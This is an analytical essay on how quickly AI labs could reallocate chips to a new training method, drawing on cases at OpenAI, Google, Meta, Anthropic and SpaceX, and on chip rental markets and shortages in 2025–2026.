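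Anthropic ran into such an error in August 2025, although it had used TPUs for years. A change to the way Claude chose its next token exposed a fault in the TPU compiler, and some answers got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic made the change on August 25 and reversed it for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12. Finding and undoing this small change took more than a week. A fault like this could do more damage in a training run, because the model might learn from faulty arithmetic for days before anyone noticed.

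In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it knew less well than Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and the model missed its planned launch in May.

Hardware fails throughout a run, and more chips mean more failures. Meta's run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 186,000 H100s would be interrupted every 16 minutes. If each interruption stopped the run for ten minutes, it would lose 38% of its time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes continuing the run on slightly fewer chips while the faulty ones are out of use, so that each failure delays the run by tens of seconds. At 30 seconds per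 failure, the run on 186,000 chips would lose about 3% of its time. A lab that already does runs of this size will have such software, but a smaller lab that suddenly got 186,000 chips might spend weeks learning to keep them running.

### Turning a serving fleet into a training cluster

Replacing the model that customers use with a newly trained one is fairly easy if both have the same architecture and size. Each copy runs on a small group of chips and doesn't need to communicate with the other copies, so a faulty server affects only its own copy. The lab can take 5% of its servers out of service, load the new model, check it and move on to the next 5%. If each batch takes 20 minutes, the whole fleet changes over in less than seven hours, and customers never lose more than 5% of capacity.

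Pretraining demands much more of the same chips than serving customers does. A trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte when it is served in 8-bit arithmetic, but training it needs 14 terabytes. The chips also have to work in step during training, so they need fast links to thousands of others, which a site designed only for inference may not have. One failed server can halt them all. Rainier's evening runs show that one cluster can both serve customers and train models if its owners plan for it, but not that an ordinary serving site in Europe can become a training cluster overnight.

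The lab can avoid much of this problem by moving its R&D inference, such as generating synthetic training data and attempts for reinforcement learning, to the serving fleet. The better-connected chips that had been doing that work could then go to the new pretraining run. For a new reinforcement learning method, the lab could use the serving chips directly for much of the work.

A new architecture loses part of this advantage. If the model needs new kernels, the lab has to write and test a version of them for each make of chip in its serving fleet before it can replace the old model everywhere. The lab could release the model on one make first, with tight usage limits. The best available capability would then jump on the first day, even if most customers waited weeks to use it.

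### Who gets to decide

Nobody will start this work without permission to use the chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained on a podcast in October 2025 how the company allocates them. Senior executives divide compute between research and products, and the heads of research divide research's share. When a new project needs chips, a small operations team looks for projects that are winding down. Brockman described allocating compute as "pain and suffering" because there are always more good proposals than chips.

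Google Brain, the research group that later became part of Google DeepMind, allocated compute through something closer to a market. David Luan, who worked there and at OpenAI, told the *Latent Space* podcast in 2024 that researchers received credits with which they could bid for chips. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about twenty colleagues to stop their own jobs. Luan thought this helped to explain why OpenAI, which could concentrate its compute on one project, got ahead in large language models. Under a system like Google Brain's, a researcher who discovered a tenfold improvement might spend months collecting chips, whereas at OpenAI a few people could agree to reassign them in one meeting if they believed the result.

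People at a lab have good reasons to be sceptical of apparent breakthroughs. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, two of which really give a very large gain, and small tests detect both. If the tests also wrongly show a large gain for 3% of the other ideas, there will be about three false successes, and only about 40% of the apparent breakthroughs will be real. These numbers are invented, but any lab that tests many ideas and hears mainly about the best results has this problem. Someone who has seen several tenfold gains disappear at larger scale would be right to discount the next one.

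Incentives can make managers resist moving chips to a new method even when the likely benefit justifies it. The team that gives up chips takes a known loss for an uncertain benefit that goes mostly to another team's project. The manager of the current training run has also promised a model by a set date and could miss it with fewer chips. Teams can protect their share by keeping every chip busy, even with jobs of little value, because idle chips are the easiest to take. High utilization in a lab's internal figures may therefore partly reflect teams defending their allocations.

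A lab may not deliver compute to a team even after promising it publicly. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that a new team working on the safety of very advanced AI would receive a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The discoverer of a new method could face similar refusals, but managers with this much discretion can also move chips to the new method quickly if they want to.

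### Which delays money can shorten

The ranges below apply to a lab that already trains frontier models. They are rough, and the ranges for internal agreement and for changing chips are judgements based on a few cases.

| Obstacle | Likely delay | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping, saving and restarting jobs | Minutes to hours | Very little, and little is needed |
| Clearing a block of well-connected chips | Hours to days | Compensate customers or rent room for displaced jobs |
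| Getting managers to agree | Days to weeks | Make agreement easier by replacing the chips that other teams lose |
| Writing kernels and dividing up a new model | Days to weeks | Pay for more engineers and coding agents, up to a point |
| Moving to an unfamiliar make of chip | Weeks to months | Rent a familiar make instead |
| Renting a large amount of extra compute | A few months | Secure it at a premium, if a supplier has any |
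| Getting capacity under new long-term contracts | 12 to 18 months | Very little once the need has arisen |

Money helps most when a nearby supplier has the right chips and is willing to sell. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 shows that a rich lab can get a lot of compute this way. But the suppliers are often competitors. Forlini notes the prospectus's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own compute needs first, and SpaceX has an AI lab of its own. If SpaceX ended its deal, Anthropic would have 90 days to move. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency migration would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, partly for duplicate capacity and partly for reworking the software. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so the move would cost roughly four to seven weeks' rent.

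Small trials before the large run are a separate source of delay. A lab needs them to become confident in the method. Spending more money is less effective at reducing this delay, because adding engineers does little to shorten a test that has to run for three weeks.

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of its parts. While the trials run, engineers can write kernels and plan how to divide the model, and managers can decide which jobs will give up their chips. Those jobs can keep running until the new one is ready to start, so if the trials take six weeks and the software takes four, the lab can reassign the chips in the last day or two. For a lab that prepares during the trials, moving the compute may add only a few days to the wait, though it could add months if the lab has to learn a new chip first.

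## How fast labs have moved compute in practice

Labs seldom announce which teams gained or lost chips, so evidence on how fast compute moves is limited. The best-documented case is the reasoning model, which arrived when labs' chips were already in use and turned out to be worth roughly as much as the tenfold method in the opening example.

### A tenfold method that started small

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. Labs train it with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with answers that software can check, such as maths and programming problems. OpenAI had reportedly been working on the idea since 2023. It released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December.

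Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. The researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1, and divided that by the compute behind GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a set of very hard science questions, the ratio was about 9. Other tests and Anthropic's models gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate of about 10 and a range of 1 to 100 for Anthropic's models. Training produced only part of this gain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra training and the longer answers contributed about equally, and the longer answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

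The first training runs for reasoning models were tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. That is a fifth of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model. 2,300 H100s running at 10% of peak speed could do it in a month. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model in the same class, took 140,000 H100-hours, or about 200 chips for a month. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than two weeks. But Nvidia and Microsoft had a head start because they first trained their models on worked solutions written by other companies' reasoning models.

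The method showed promise in even smaller runs. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, against training compute. Epoch AI reads the chart as showing that an early version of o1, trained with about a ten-thousandth of o3's reinforcement learning compute, already scored around 25%. A researcher could have got that result without taking chips from other projects.

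OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and released o3 four months after the full o1. Ord infers that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about ten times as much as o3, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match it on some tests. OpenAI has not published absolute figures. The table assumes that o1 used as much reinforcement learning compute as R1. Epoch AI considers this a reasonable but uncertain baseline, since o1 is probably the larger model. The table also assumes 30 days of training at 10% of peak speed, and steady growth in OpenAI's fleet between the year-end estimates.

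| Model | Full release | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | H100s for 30 days | OpenAI's fleet around that time (H100e) | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 6 × 10²³ | 2,300 | 200,000 (mid-2024) | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 23,000 | 386,000 (end of 2024) | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 234,000 | 820,000 (mid-2025) | 29% |

On these assumptions, the method's compute grew a hundredfold while the fleet grew about fourfold, so OpenAI must have given it a much larger share of its chips. But that share started so small that the early increases would have displaced very little other work. When GPT-4.5's training run ended in about September 2024, between a quarter and three-fifths of the chips it had used would have been enough for o3. Only GPT-5 needed a big part of the fleet, and that share would fall to about a tenth if OpenAI spread the training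 over three months.

Rivals released their own reasoning models within three to five months of o1's preview. Google released an experimental model in December 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic added a reasoning mode to Claude in February. They may have begun work before they saw o1, so these gaps do not measure how long it takes to copy a method from scratch. The gaps do suggest that labs could start without much difficulty even when their chips were already in use. Starting took little money, as Amodei explained in his January 2025 essay. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this kind of training was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were hurrying to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions.

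A tenfold pretraining method would be much harder to start. Matching the existing frontier would take 18,600 H100e for 90 days, more than twenty times the chip time in the table's first row. The makers of reasoning models could also start from a base model they already had.

### Why OpenAI did not scale it faster

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had taken more than the one before. A shortage of chips was probably not the main limit on OpenAI's final runs, because the company had already completed a larger run and had added more chips since.

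According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI focused on post-training because more compute brought the largest gain there. Labs had usually spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With new post-training techniques, the lab can get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training budget then costs only $4 million more and helps at least as much as tripling the $200 million pretraining budget.

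OpenAI favoured post-training, but it could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both scale and post-training. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large model because the model has to attempt every task. It also requires designing many good tasks and reliable ways to grade them. SemiAnalysis adds that larger reinforcement-learning runs hit new bottlenecks throughout labs' infrastructure.

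Compute limited OpenAI mainly by restricting how many experiments it could run. Its R&D compute spending grew by more than half in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, it still could not test everything it wanted to in time. More chips would have let it run more trials at once. They would have helped less with trials that each depended on the last, and would not have eased the shortage of tasks, except where a model could write them. This account is an outsider's reconstruction.

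When SpaceXAI, then called xAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had done reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. It found the chips for this within ten months of o1's preview, even though it had the smallest fleet of the five frontier labs at the end of 2025. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals, which fits the idea that chips were not the scarcest input, but it may have had other weaknesses.

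In May 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. A method that starts small can therefore improve very quickly for a year or so before it needs more chips than a lab can easily free from other work.

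Google may have been slower to start because of how it allocated its compute. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo and later on Google's Gemini models, told Bloomberg he had believed that reinforcement learning was "the next frontier" and that Google was giving post-training too little compute. He left in 2024 to found a startup with a colleague who agreed with him (Bloomberg article republished in The Star, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026)). As the founder of a rival company, he has some reason to describe Google as slow, and Google's reasoning model came only three months after OpenAI's. If he is right, though, a shortage of free compute held the method back before anyone had publicly shown its value, when its supporters had the weakest case for taking chips from other teams.

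### Taking chips from products

OpenAI shut down Sora, its video-generation app, in March 2026. *Silicon ceiling* (2026), an article about the shortage of compute, describes the decision as abrupt and attributes it to a need to redirect scarce computing power. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI did it partly to free compute for coding and business products, which would run on a new model code-named Spud. Low (2026), who reposted the news on a blog, also reports that traffic on the service businesses use to access OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March.

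OpenAI gave up a whole product, Sora, because it had a better use for the chips, as the economic argument predicts. The number of chips Sora had been using is not public. The move was also technically easy, because the chips only had to load a different model. SpaceX seems to have made a similar choice later in the year. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), Elon Musk sidelined the company's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, while SpaceX rented chips to other labs.

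Meta's change may have been much larger. In mid-2025, about half of its AI chips were running recommender systems for posts and advertisements. Late that year it made frontier AI a priority, and Mark Zuckerberg promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Meta then shifted its compute substantially towards frontier AI, but Meta has not said by how much.

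The available estimates don't show whether Meta's frontier lab had more than half of the company's chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the median estimate for the lab was 996,000, or 43%. If a fifth of Meta's chips were too new to be running, the lab had about 54% of the rest. Neither figure is clearly different from half, and the estimate for the lab depends on guesses about how Meta divided its chips. Meta had also begun to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the lab could gain chips without the recommender systems losing any. Even a tenth of Meta's chips is 230,000 H100e, more than the 186,000 that the full run with the tenfold method would need.

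In August 2026 Dylan Patel said that labs had been moving compute from inference to R&D for three months, but his evidence was also indirect. He pointed out that Anthropic adds compute almost every month. Early in the year its revenue rose sharply even in a month when it added less compute than the month before, so a large part of its capacity must have been going to customers. By August it was no longer adding $25 billion of annualised revenue a month, and he concluded that a larger part of each new megawatt was going to research.

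Revenue growth could have slowed for other reasons. In the same interview, Patel said that the labs were holding back their best models, and that this limits how much they earn per megawatt. If so, slower revenue growth is weak evidence of where the chips went. Anthropic's third quarter, in which growth slowed and compute costs jumped, fits either explanation.

Even if Patel is right, the number of chips serving customers may not have fallen. A fleet that quadruples in a year grows by about 41% in three months. If a lab uses 40% of its chips for inference and gives all the new ones to research, then after three months inference will have fallen to 28% of the fleet while still running on as many chips as before. Reports that a lab has "shifted" compute often don't make clear whether it took chips away from existing work or only decided where new ones would go. Assigning new chips is much easier,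 because nobody has to stop work.

### Disputes at Google

The best evidence about chips that a company took away from people using them comes from Google. Andrew Dai, a former researcher in its AI lab, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. A quarter is about as long as the 90-day run with the tenfold method would take.

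Dai also described leaving Google to found a company because he concluded that he would never get enough compute there to build AI that understood images better. In the summer of 2025 he had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither Gemini nor rivals' models could tell. Google keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, which shrinks when the company is training large models. In The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, says that researchers need many chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale. The pause and Dai's departure suggest that a lab can free up chips more easily for a project its leaders already believe in than for an unproven idea.

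Leaders can also find chips for one person. When Anna Goldie was about to leave Google DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from his own startup. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, *Wall Street Journal*, October 2026). He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, in June 2026 according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google's managers were evidently able to take chips from a team whose leader had cost the company billions, but losing the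 chips may have helped to drive him away. Measuring the effects of redirecting compute only in chip-hours would leave out departures like his.

The *Journal*'s story followed months of similar reports. The August Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) describes how Google co-founder Sergey Brin used his informal power to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Two of Cai's sources said that limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months after internal tests showed that it trailed rivals, including in coding.

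Google's shortfall in coding suggests that labs don't always move chips to their most valuable use. Anthropic had already shown that coding models could earn a great deal, and Google had one of the world's largest fleets of chips. Yet by these accounts Google underinvested in coding for long enough to fall behind. The sources were anonymous and may have had their own quarrels with the leadership, but their explanation is plausible, because disagreement among powerful managers often slows large companies.

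On August 5, Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would replace Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. Senior people in the cloud business expected this to ease their conflict with the lab over chips. An engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". In October, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for compute, which can limit the cloud business's sales (EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026)).

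Pichai also said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. Google may still be able to respond quickly to a discovery. According to a CNBC source cited in The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, Google divides its compute among research teams, products and cloud customers years in advance but can change its priorities with little notice. A team working on a new method could therefore lose compute suddenly, or gain it if the method becomes a priority.

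### A promise that OpenAI did not keep

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of its compute over four years. *Fortune* reported that the team never received most of it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

The promise would have become easy to keep, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured and so did not grow with the fleet. At the start of 2024 the company had about 103,000 H100e, a fifth of which is about 21,000. That would have been 5% of the fleet by the end of 2024 and little more than 1% by the end of 2025. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise these figures, but probably not enough to make the promise too hard to keep.

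OpenAI could have met its compute commitment to the team gradually, out of new deliveries. Its managers apparently thought other uses were worth more, and they had no binding obligation to the team. They would presumably be more willing to give compute to a method that promised a better product. But the episode is a reason to be cautious about companies' statements on compute, including Zuckerberg's promise to Meta's new lab and Pichai's about Google DeepMind. A public announcement shows what a company intends, or wants people to think it intends, but the chips may still go elsewhere.

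### How far these cases can be trusted

The public learns how a lab uses its compute mostly when something goes wrong or a product is discontinued. A researcher who quits over lost chips may talk to a reporter, but one who gets 20,000 chips within days of asking has little reason to. The public cases therefore probably make labs look slower and more quarrelsome than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, since nobody reports on the ideas that researchers kept to themselves because they expected a refusal. Antonoglou's and Dai's cases became known only because they left and founded companies.

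None of the cases includes all the information needed to measure a transfer: the number of chips, the date of the decision and the date the new work began. For Google's paused projects, there is a duration but no figure for the amount of compute. For Meta, there is a rough estimate of the starting share but no reliable figure for the share afterwards. For reasoning models, there are release dates and approximate amounts of compute, but the months between releases include research, testing and launch preparation, so moving chips could account for only a small part of that time.

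No lab in these cases knew beforehand that it had a tenfold method, either. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models came almost a year after o1's preview, and its range was very wide. In September 2024, OpenAI had good scores in maths and science and a curve that was still rising. If its managers had known the multiplier, they might have given the method more chips and more experiments straight away, but they would still have needed the tasks.

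Google's 2024 pause is probably the closer precedent for a pretraining method, which can use the training data a lab already has. Managers there stopped other people's research for a quarter to make room for an ordinary training run, so they would very likely do the same for one they believed was worth ten times as much.

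## When spare capacity exists

When Google paused research projects in 2024, it took chips from people who were using them. A lab can avoid that if it has spare capacity, meaning compute it can give to a new method without stopping work it values. Even an industry short of chips has some spare capacity, but much of it belongs to companies other than the one that discovered the method, or is too scattered for a large training run.

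### New deliveries

Growing labs receive new chips all the time and can use them without stopping existing work. At its recent pace of quadrupling each year, OpenAI's fleet grows by about 41% every three months. Starting from the median estimate of 1,743,000 H100e at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have gained about 720,000 H100e by the end of March. That is enough for nearly four full runs with the tenfold method, each of which needs 186,000 H100e.

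The table shows how long OpenAI would need to collect enough chips from deliveries alone, starting from the same fleet.

| Share of deliveries given to the new method | Run that matches the frontier (18,600 H100e) | Full run (186,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 days | 27 days |
| A quarter | 11 days | 94 days |
| A tenth | 27 days | 191 days |

Real deliveries are less even than this. Data centres open in stages, so a lab may get 100,000 chips in one week and hardly any in the next month. Supply is also uneven. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

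Labs' growth may also slow. Epoch AI noted that outside forecasts in May 2026 still implied roughly another quadrupling for OpenAI and Anthropic that year, but it estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew at that rate, it would gain about 450,000 H100e in three months, enough for 2.4 full runs. Training runs are growing too. By the end of 2026, OpenAI might have 7 million H100e and gain 2.9 million in the following three months, but if frontier runs had grown fivefold, each would need 930,000, so the deliveries would cover about three runs.

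In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online before August or September. (GPUs are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells.) A company that has booked chips can still decide which of its projects will use them. However, labs influence the networking and storage of the large clusters they rent, and these early choices limit what they can use the clusters for later.

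Labs also need new chips to serve waiting customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while a fleet that quadruples in a year grows by only 41% in a quarter. Unless each chip began to earn far more, Anthropic needed most of its new capacity to keep up with sales. It could have given those chips to a new method without interrupting any jobs, but it would have lost revenue, just as if it had taken chips from existing customers. No lab has published how much of its next quarter's capacity it leaves uncommitted.

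### Gaps between runs and quiet hours

The end of a large training run frees a big block of well-connected chips in a single day, which suits a new pretraining method better than almost any other source of compute. If a lab does 90-day runs back to back and a discovery comes at a random time, the current run will end 45 days later on average, and within 30 days a third of the time. The lab will have planned another run for those chips, but postponing a run wastes less compute than abandoning one partway through.

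A frontier lab can fill any gap between training runs with experiments, but a smaller company may have no other use for its cluster. One broker expects AI companies to rent out their servers whenever they aren't training, according to reporting by the news site The Information, relayed in McKay (2026), *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*.

Customer demand also varies by time of day. In early 2026, Anthropic counted subscribers' use more heavily against their limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when both Europeans and Americans are at work (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). This suggests that Anthropic had spare capacity at other times, though not how much. If a lab needs 870,000 H100e to serve customers at the busiest hour, and demand falls by 40% for eight hours a night, then 348,000 H100e are free for those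 eight hours. That is equivalent to 116,000 running around the clock, or more than half of what the full run needs.

A pretraining run would get much less than that, because many of the chips lack the links it needs and the lab may already use them at night for other work. Labs also try to fill off-peak hours. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has encouraged customers to shift their work to those times. A new reinforcement learning method could use more of this capacity.

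### Companies with more compute than they use

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that a rival, SpaceX's AI lab, had been using for its Grok models. Epoch AI estimates its size at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, enough for the full run with the tenfold method and more than half of a second one.

Anthropic began using this capacity quickly. The companies announced the deal at the start of May, and by June 8 Anthropic had lifted its peak-hour restrictions, according to Alderson. A rich lab can therefore use another company's spare capacity to serve its own customers in about a month. Starting a large training run there would probably take longer, because the lab would have to get all the chips working together.

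The price was high. Alderson puts it at $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.70 an hour per H100e if the whole payment was for Colossus 1. The true rate is somewhat lower because the deal also included part of a second site. In March, a one-year contract for an H100 had cost $2.35 an hour. Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, even though it already owned more AI compute than any other company.

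SpaceX had this capacity to rent partly because it had struggled to use it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Alderson suspects that demand for Grok had also fallen short of expectations. A site that works poorly in a larger training cluster can still serve customers well, but a renter using Colossus 1 in a run across several sites might have had the same problems as SpaceX.

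Other companies have had compute to spare. During the summer, Meta talked about leasing out some of its compute. The technology critic Ed Zitron, quoted by ARPU, took this as a sign that Meta had built too much. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that AI startups were quietly renting out spare servers on a smaller scale. According to McKay, one of them was a well-known company that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

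Subletting alone is poor evidence of a surplus. SemiAnalysis noticed it in the spring, at the height of the shortage, and compared the companies subletting their chips to people who rent out their apartments during the Monaco Grand Prix. They may have had a use for the chips but preferred the money. By December, the brokers said, some companies wanted to recover losses on servers they weren't using. Nobody has published a total for this unused capacity. A startup's leftover servers are more likely to suit a test than a frontier run.

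A larger block will become available in early 2027. SemiAnalysis told clients in November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, and that SpaceX was already looking for another tenant, as the Chinese feed SpaceX资讯 (2026) reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the whole block could do the matching run in about 34 days but would need 11 months for the full run.

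### The rest of the world's chips

The median estimates for the five frontier labs at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e. Between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, which leaves 6 to 10 million outside those labs. Epoch AI judges that the five labs probably had less than half of the total. The full run would need only 2 or 3% of the compute outside them.

Very little of that remainder is idle. Epoch AI says its likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and people working on images, biology, robotics and recommendations. A discoverer would usually have to outbid these users. It would also have few owners to deal with, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

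Existing contracts limit how fast chips change hands. Suppose half of 8 million H100e is on two-year leases that expire at an even rate. About 170,000 would then come up for renewal each month, almost enough for the full run. But customers often renew. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that AI labs were keeping their old H100 and H200 clusters and that some customers had extended H100 contracts to 2028, so few of those chips returned to the market.

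The largest labs may also absorb much of this compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. A lab that needed extra chips would then have few renters to outbid other than its closest rival.

### How severe the shortage is

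In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate whether the world had enough chips to meet demand for AI. The researchers took Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and calculated how many tokens they could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. That number depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it replies.

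| Length of prompt, for an answer of 1,000 tokens | Tokens the chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

One estimate put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily produce that many tokens in answer to short questions, but perhaps not in long coding sessions. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity would nearly triple each year. Even if capacity began at five times demand (20 billion tokens a second against 4 billion), demand would overtake it in about 18 months.

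The researchers call these estimates highly uncertain. The range for demand assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The tenfold growth figure comes from token counts at Google and across the industry, which combine large and small models. If small models produced most of the new tokens, demand for compute grew much less than tenfold.

Demand has since become harder to judge. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that usage surged in 2026 but spending on AI slowed, because a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and competition from cheap open models had pushed down the price of tokens. Epoch AI had expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, but it also expected customers to switch to smaller models, which alone can lower the average price. Still, the slowdown in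 spending is a reason to doubt that demand for the largest models will keep growing tenfold.

Rents are more direct evidence because they are what people pay for the chips themselves. The H100's one-year rent rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the suppliers it asked had none. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps labs find chips, so it profits from a lively market, but later figures from others also show that rents rose. Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving its best Nvidia chips by 20% in the summer. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described companies that had always rented chips and now struggled to find enough.

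Some rental prices then began to fall. The next table covers Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, and the older H200. The first three rows use figures from the data firm Silicon Data, cited in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The next three rows use the firm Ornn's index of actual transactions, and the last uses SemiAnalysis' November note to clients. SpaceX资讯 reported the figures in these last four rows.

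| What customers rented | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|
| B200, no long-term contract | May to November 2026 | +28% |
| B200, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | +22% |
| B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% |
| B200 | November 8 to late November | −9%, to $9.07 an hour |
| H200 | November 11 to late November | −16%, to $6.53 an hour |
| B300 | Mid-October to late November | −24%, to $10.87 an hour |
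| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | November | −20 to −35%, to $10–12 an hour |

These figures are compatible, since rents can fall for a few weeks and still be well above their May level. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November. But by November 28 the B200's rent had risen 4.7% in a week, while the B300's had fallen again (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). Chips were still expensive at the start of December, but they were no longer getting steadily scarcer.

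An earlier GPU shortage ended in a glut. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, some customers paid more than $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023. Investors invested heavily in new clusters, which arrived late and at the same time, and rents fell to about $2 an hour.

### Why shortage and surplus coexist

Chips are not all interchangeable, so one company can badly need compute while another, or even the same company, is trying to get rid of some.

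This is partly because customers want chips for different lengths of time. AI labs dominate contracts of four or five years, often for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts, or roughly 60,000 to 120,000 H100e at the power draw of a GB200. Capacity for rent by the hour or month is largely what remains. Anyone who needed a big cluster for three months in the spring of 2026 could therefore find nothing, although companies all over the world held chips under long contracts. Between May and November, rents without a long contract rose twice as much as rents on two-year contracts, which suggests that customers were more worried about getting chips immediately than about getting them in 2028. SpaceX's offer for the H200s also suggests this. It asked about $5 an hour for chips available in early 2027, 23% less than the going rate in November.

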